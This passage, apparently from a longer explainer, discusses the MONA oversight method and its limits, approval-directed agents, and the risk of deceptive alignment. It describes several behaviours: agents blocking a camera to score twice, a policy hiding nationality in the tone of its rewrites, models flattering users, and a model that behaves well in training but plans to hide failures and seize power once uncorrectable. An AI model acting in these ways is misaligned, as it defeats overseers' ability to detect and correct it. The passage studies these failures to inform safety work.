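MONA can't teach a policy good strategies whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored it in advance would probably have discouraged it. Because of this limitation, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought developers could usually detect and fix.

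The downside also depends on how well the overseer predicts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines another of the original experiments, in which a simulated agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. In the original data, agents with ordinary training cheated this way 91.5% of the time and did the task properly 7.7% of the time. With MONA and a perfect overseer, they never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time.

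Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this low rate mainly to too little training. The run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it is weak evidence of how well a learned overseer would do with full training.

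A developer might try to improve the overseer's foresight by letting it see what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of a model make a decision from each rewrite, and based the overseer's approval on the result. The policy again learned to put nationality into the tone of the rewrite, because the fixed model responded to it.

Even accurate predictions can bring the problem back. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market to predict how good the loan decisions will be after each rewrite. Traders who notice the nationality hidden in a rewrite will correctly predict a high score, and the overseer will approve it without knowing why. For MONA to work, the overseer has to reward plans that make sense to it, not just plans that are accurately predicted to succeed.

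MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. A policy writing a program can still copy the expected test results into the code, and a chatbot can still flatter a user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use steps small enough for the overseer to judge and to combine MONA with better oversight of each step.

### Approval of the plan itself

Under MONA, the policy can still gain by making the overseer overrate its current step. Steven Byrnes, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, considers how an agent might also lack that motive. If an agent tries to get the best rating from a person later, deceiving that person may be a good plan. But if the person's present judgement decides which plans the agent pursues, a plan to deceive them immediately gets a low rating.

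Byrnes compares this to pride. Alex is proud of being honest and greatly admires someone who values honesty. He wants that person's approval, but he wouldn't lie to win it, even if he were certain to get away with it, because he already imagines the person disapproving of the lie, though it might impress them in reality later.

In the example about hidden failures, this would remove the 70% threshold. The plan to hide a failure would score badly no matter how unlikely the judge was to discover it, as long as the agent's internal version of the judge understood the plan. MONA doesn't provide this protection within a single step, because its overseer scores the action and may never see the reasoning behind it.

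Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build such an agent. Pride doesn't always stop people from lying, since other motives can outweigh it. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that the post only gave an example of a kind of motivation human brains can have, and offered no plan for aligning AI.

### Good behaviour while someone is watching

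Shlegeris distinguished these oversight problems from what he called the catastrophe problem. Even if every rating were perfect, a model could behave well during training because it was waiting for a chance to seize power.

Suppose one model always admits its failures. Another admits them throughout training, but will start hiding them once it believes nobody can correct it. A perfect judge gives both models the same score of 0.3 for every failure during training. Any reward based only on their outputs will be the same for both, so training on it doesn't favour the honest model. Which one a developer gets depends on other things, such as the starting model and how its behaviour carries over to new situations. Catching more hidden failures doesn't help, because the second model doesn't hide any during training.

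A commenter on Shlegeris's post objected that this applies to every form of reinforcement learning that judges only outputs, including debate and recursive reward modelling. The commenter asked why RLHF should then be more likely than those methods to end in catastrophe, and said that people rarely argued for that claim.

The objection is right about the problem as Shlegeris stated it. A better overseer could still help by doing more than rating ordinary outputs. For example, a team could search for inputs that make the model behave badly, including situations where it seems to be unobserved. The waiting model might then misbehave, unless it recognised the test. Researchers could also examine the model's internal activity, as informed oversight would require. But developers can do either whether their training ratings come from unaided people, assisted people or an AI.

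Better ratings during training might still make a model less likely to become deceptive, even though they wouldn't reveal a model that was already behaving well to avoid correction. A rater who often misses hidden failures rewards the model for hiding them, and the habit could spread to more serious situations. Heath cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models went from sycophancy to subtler ways of tampering with their reward.
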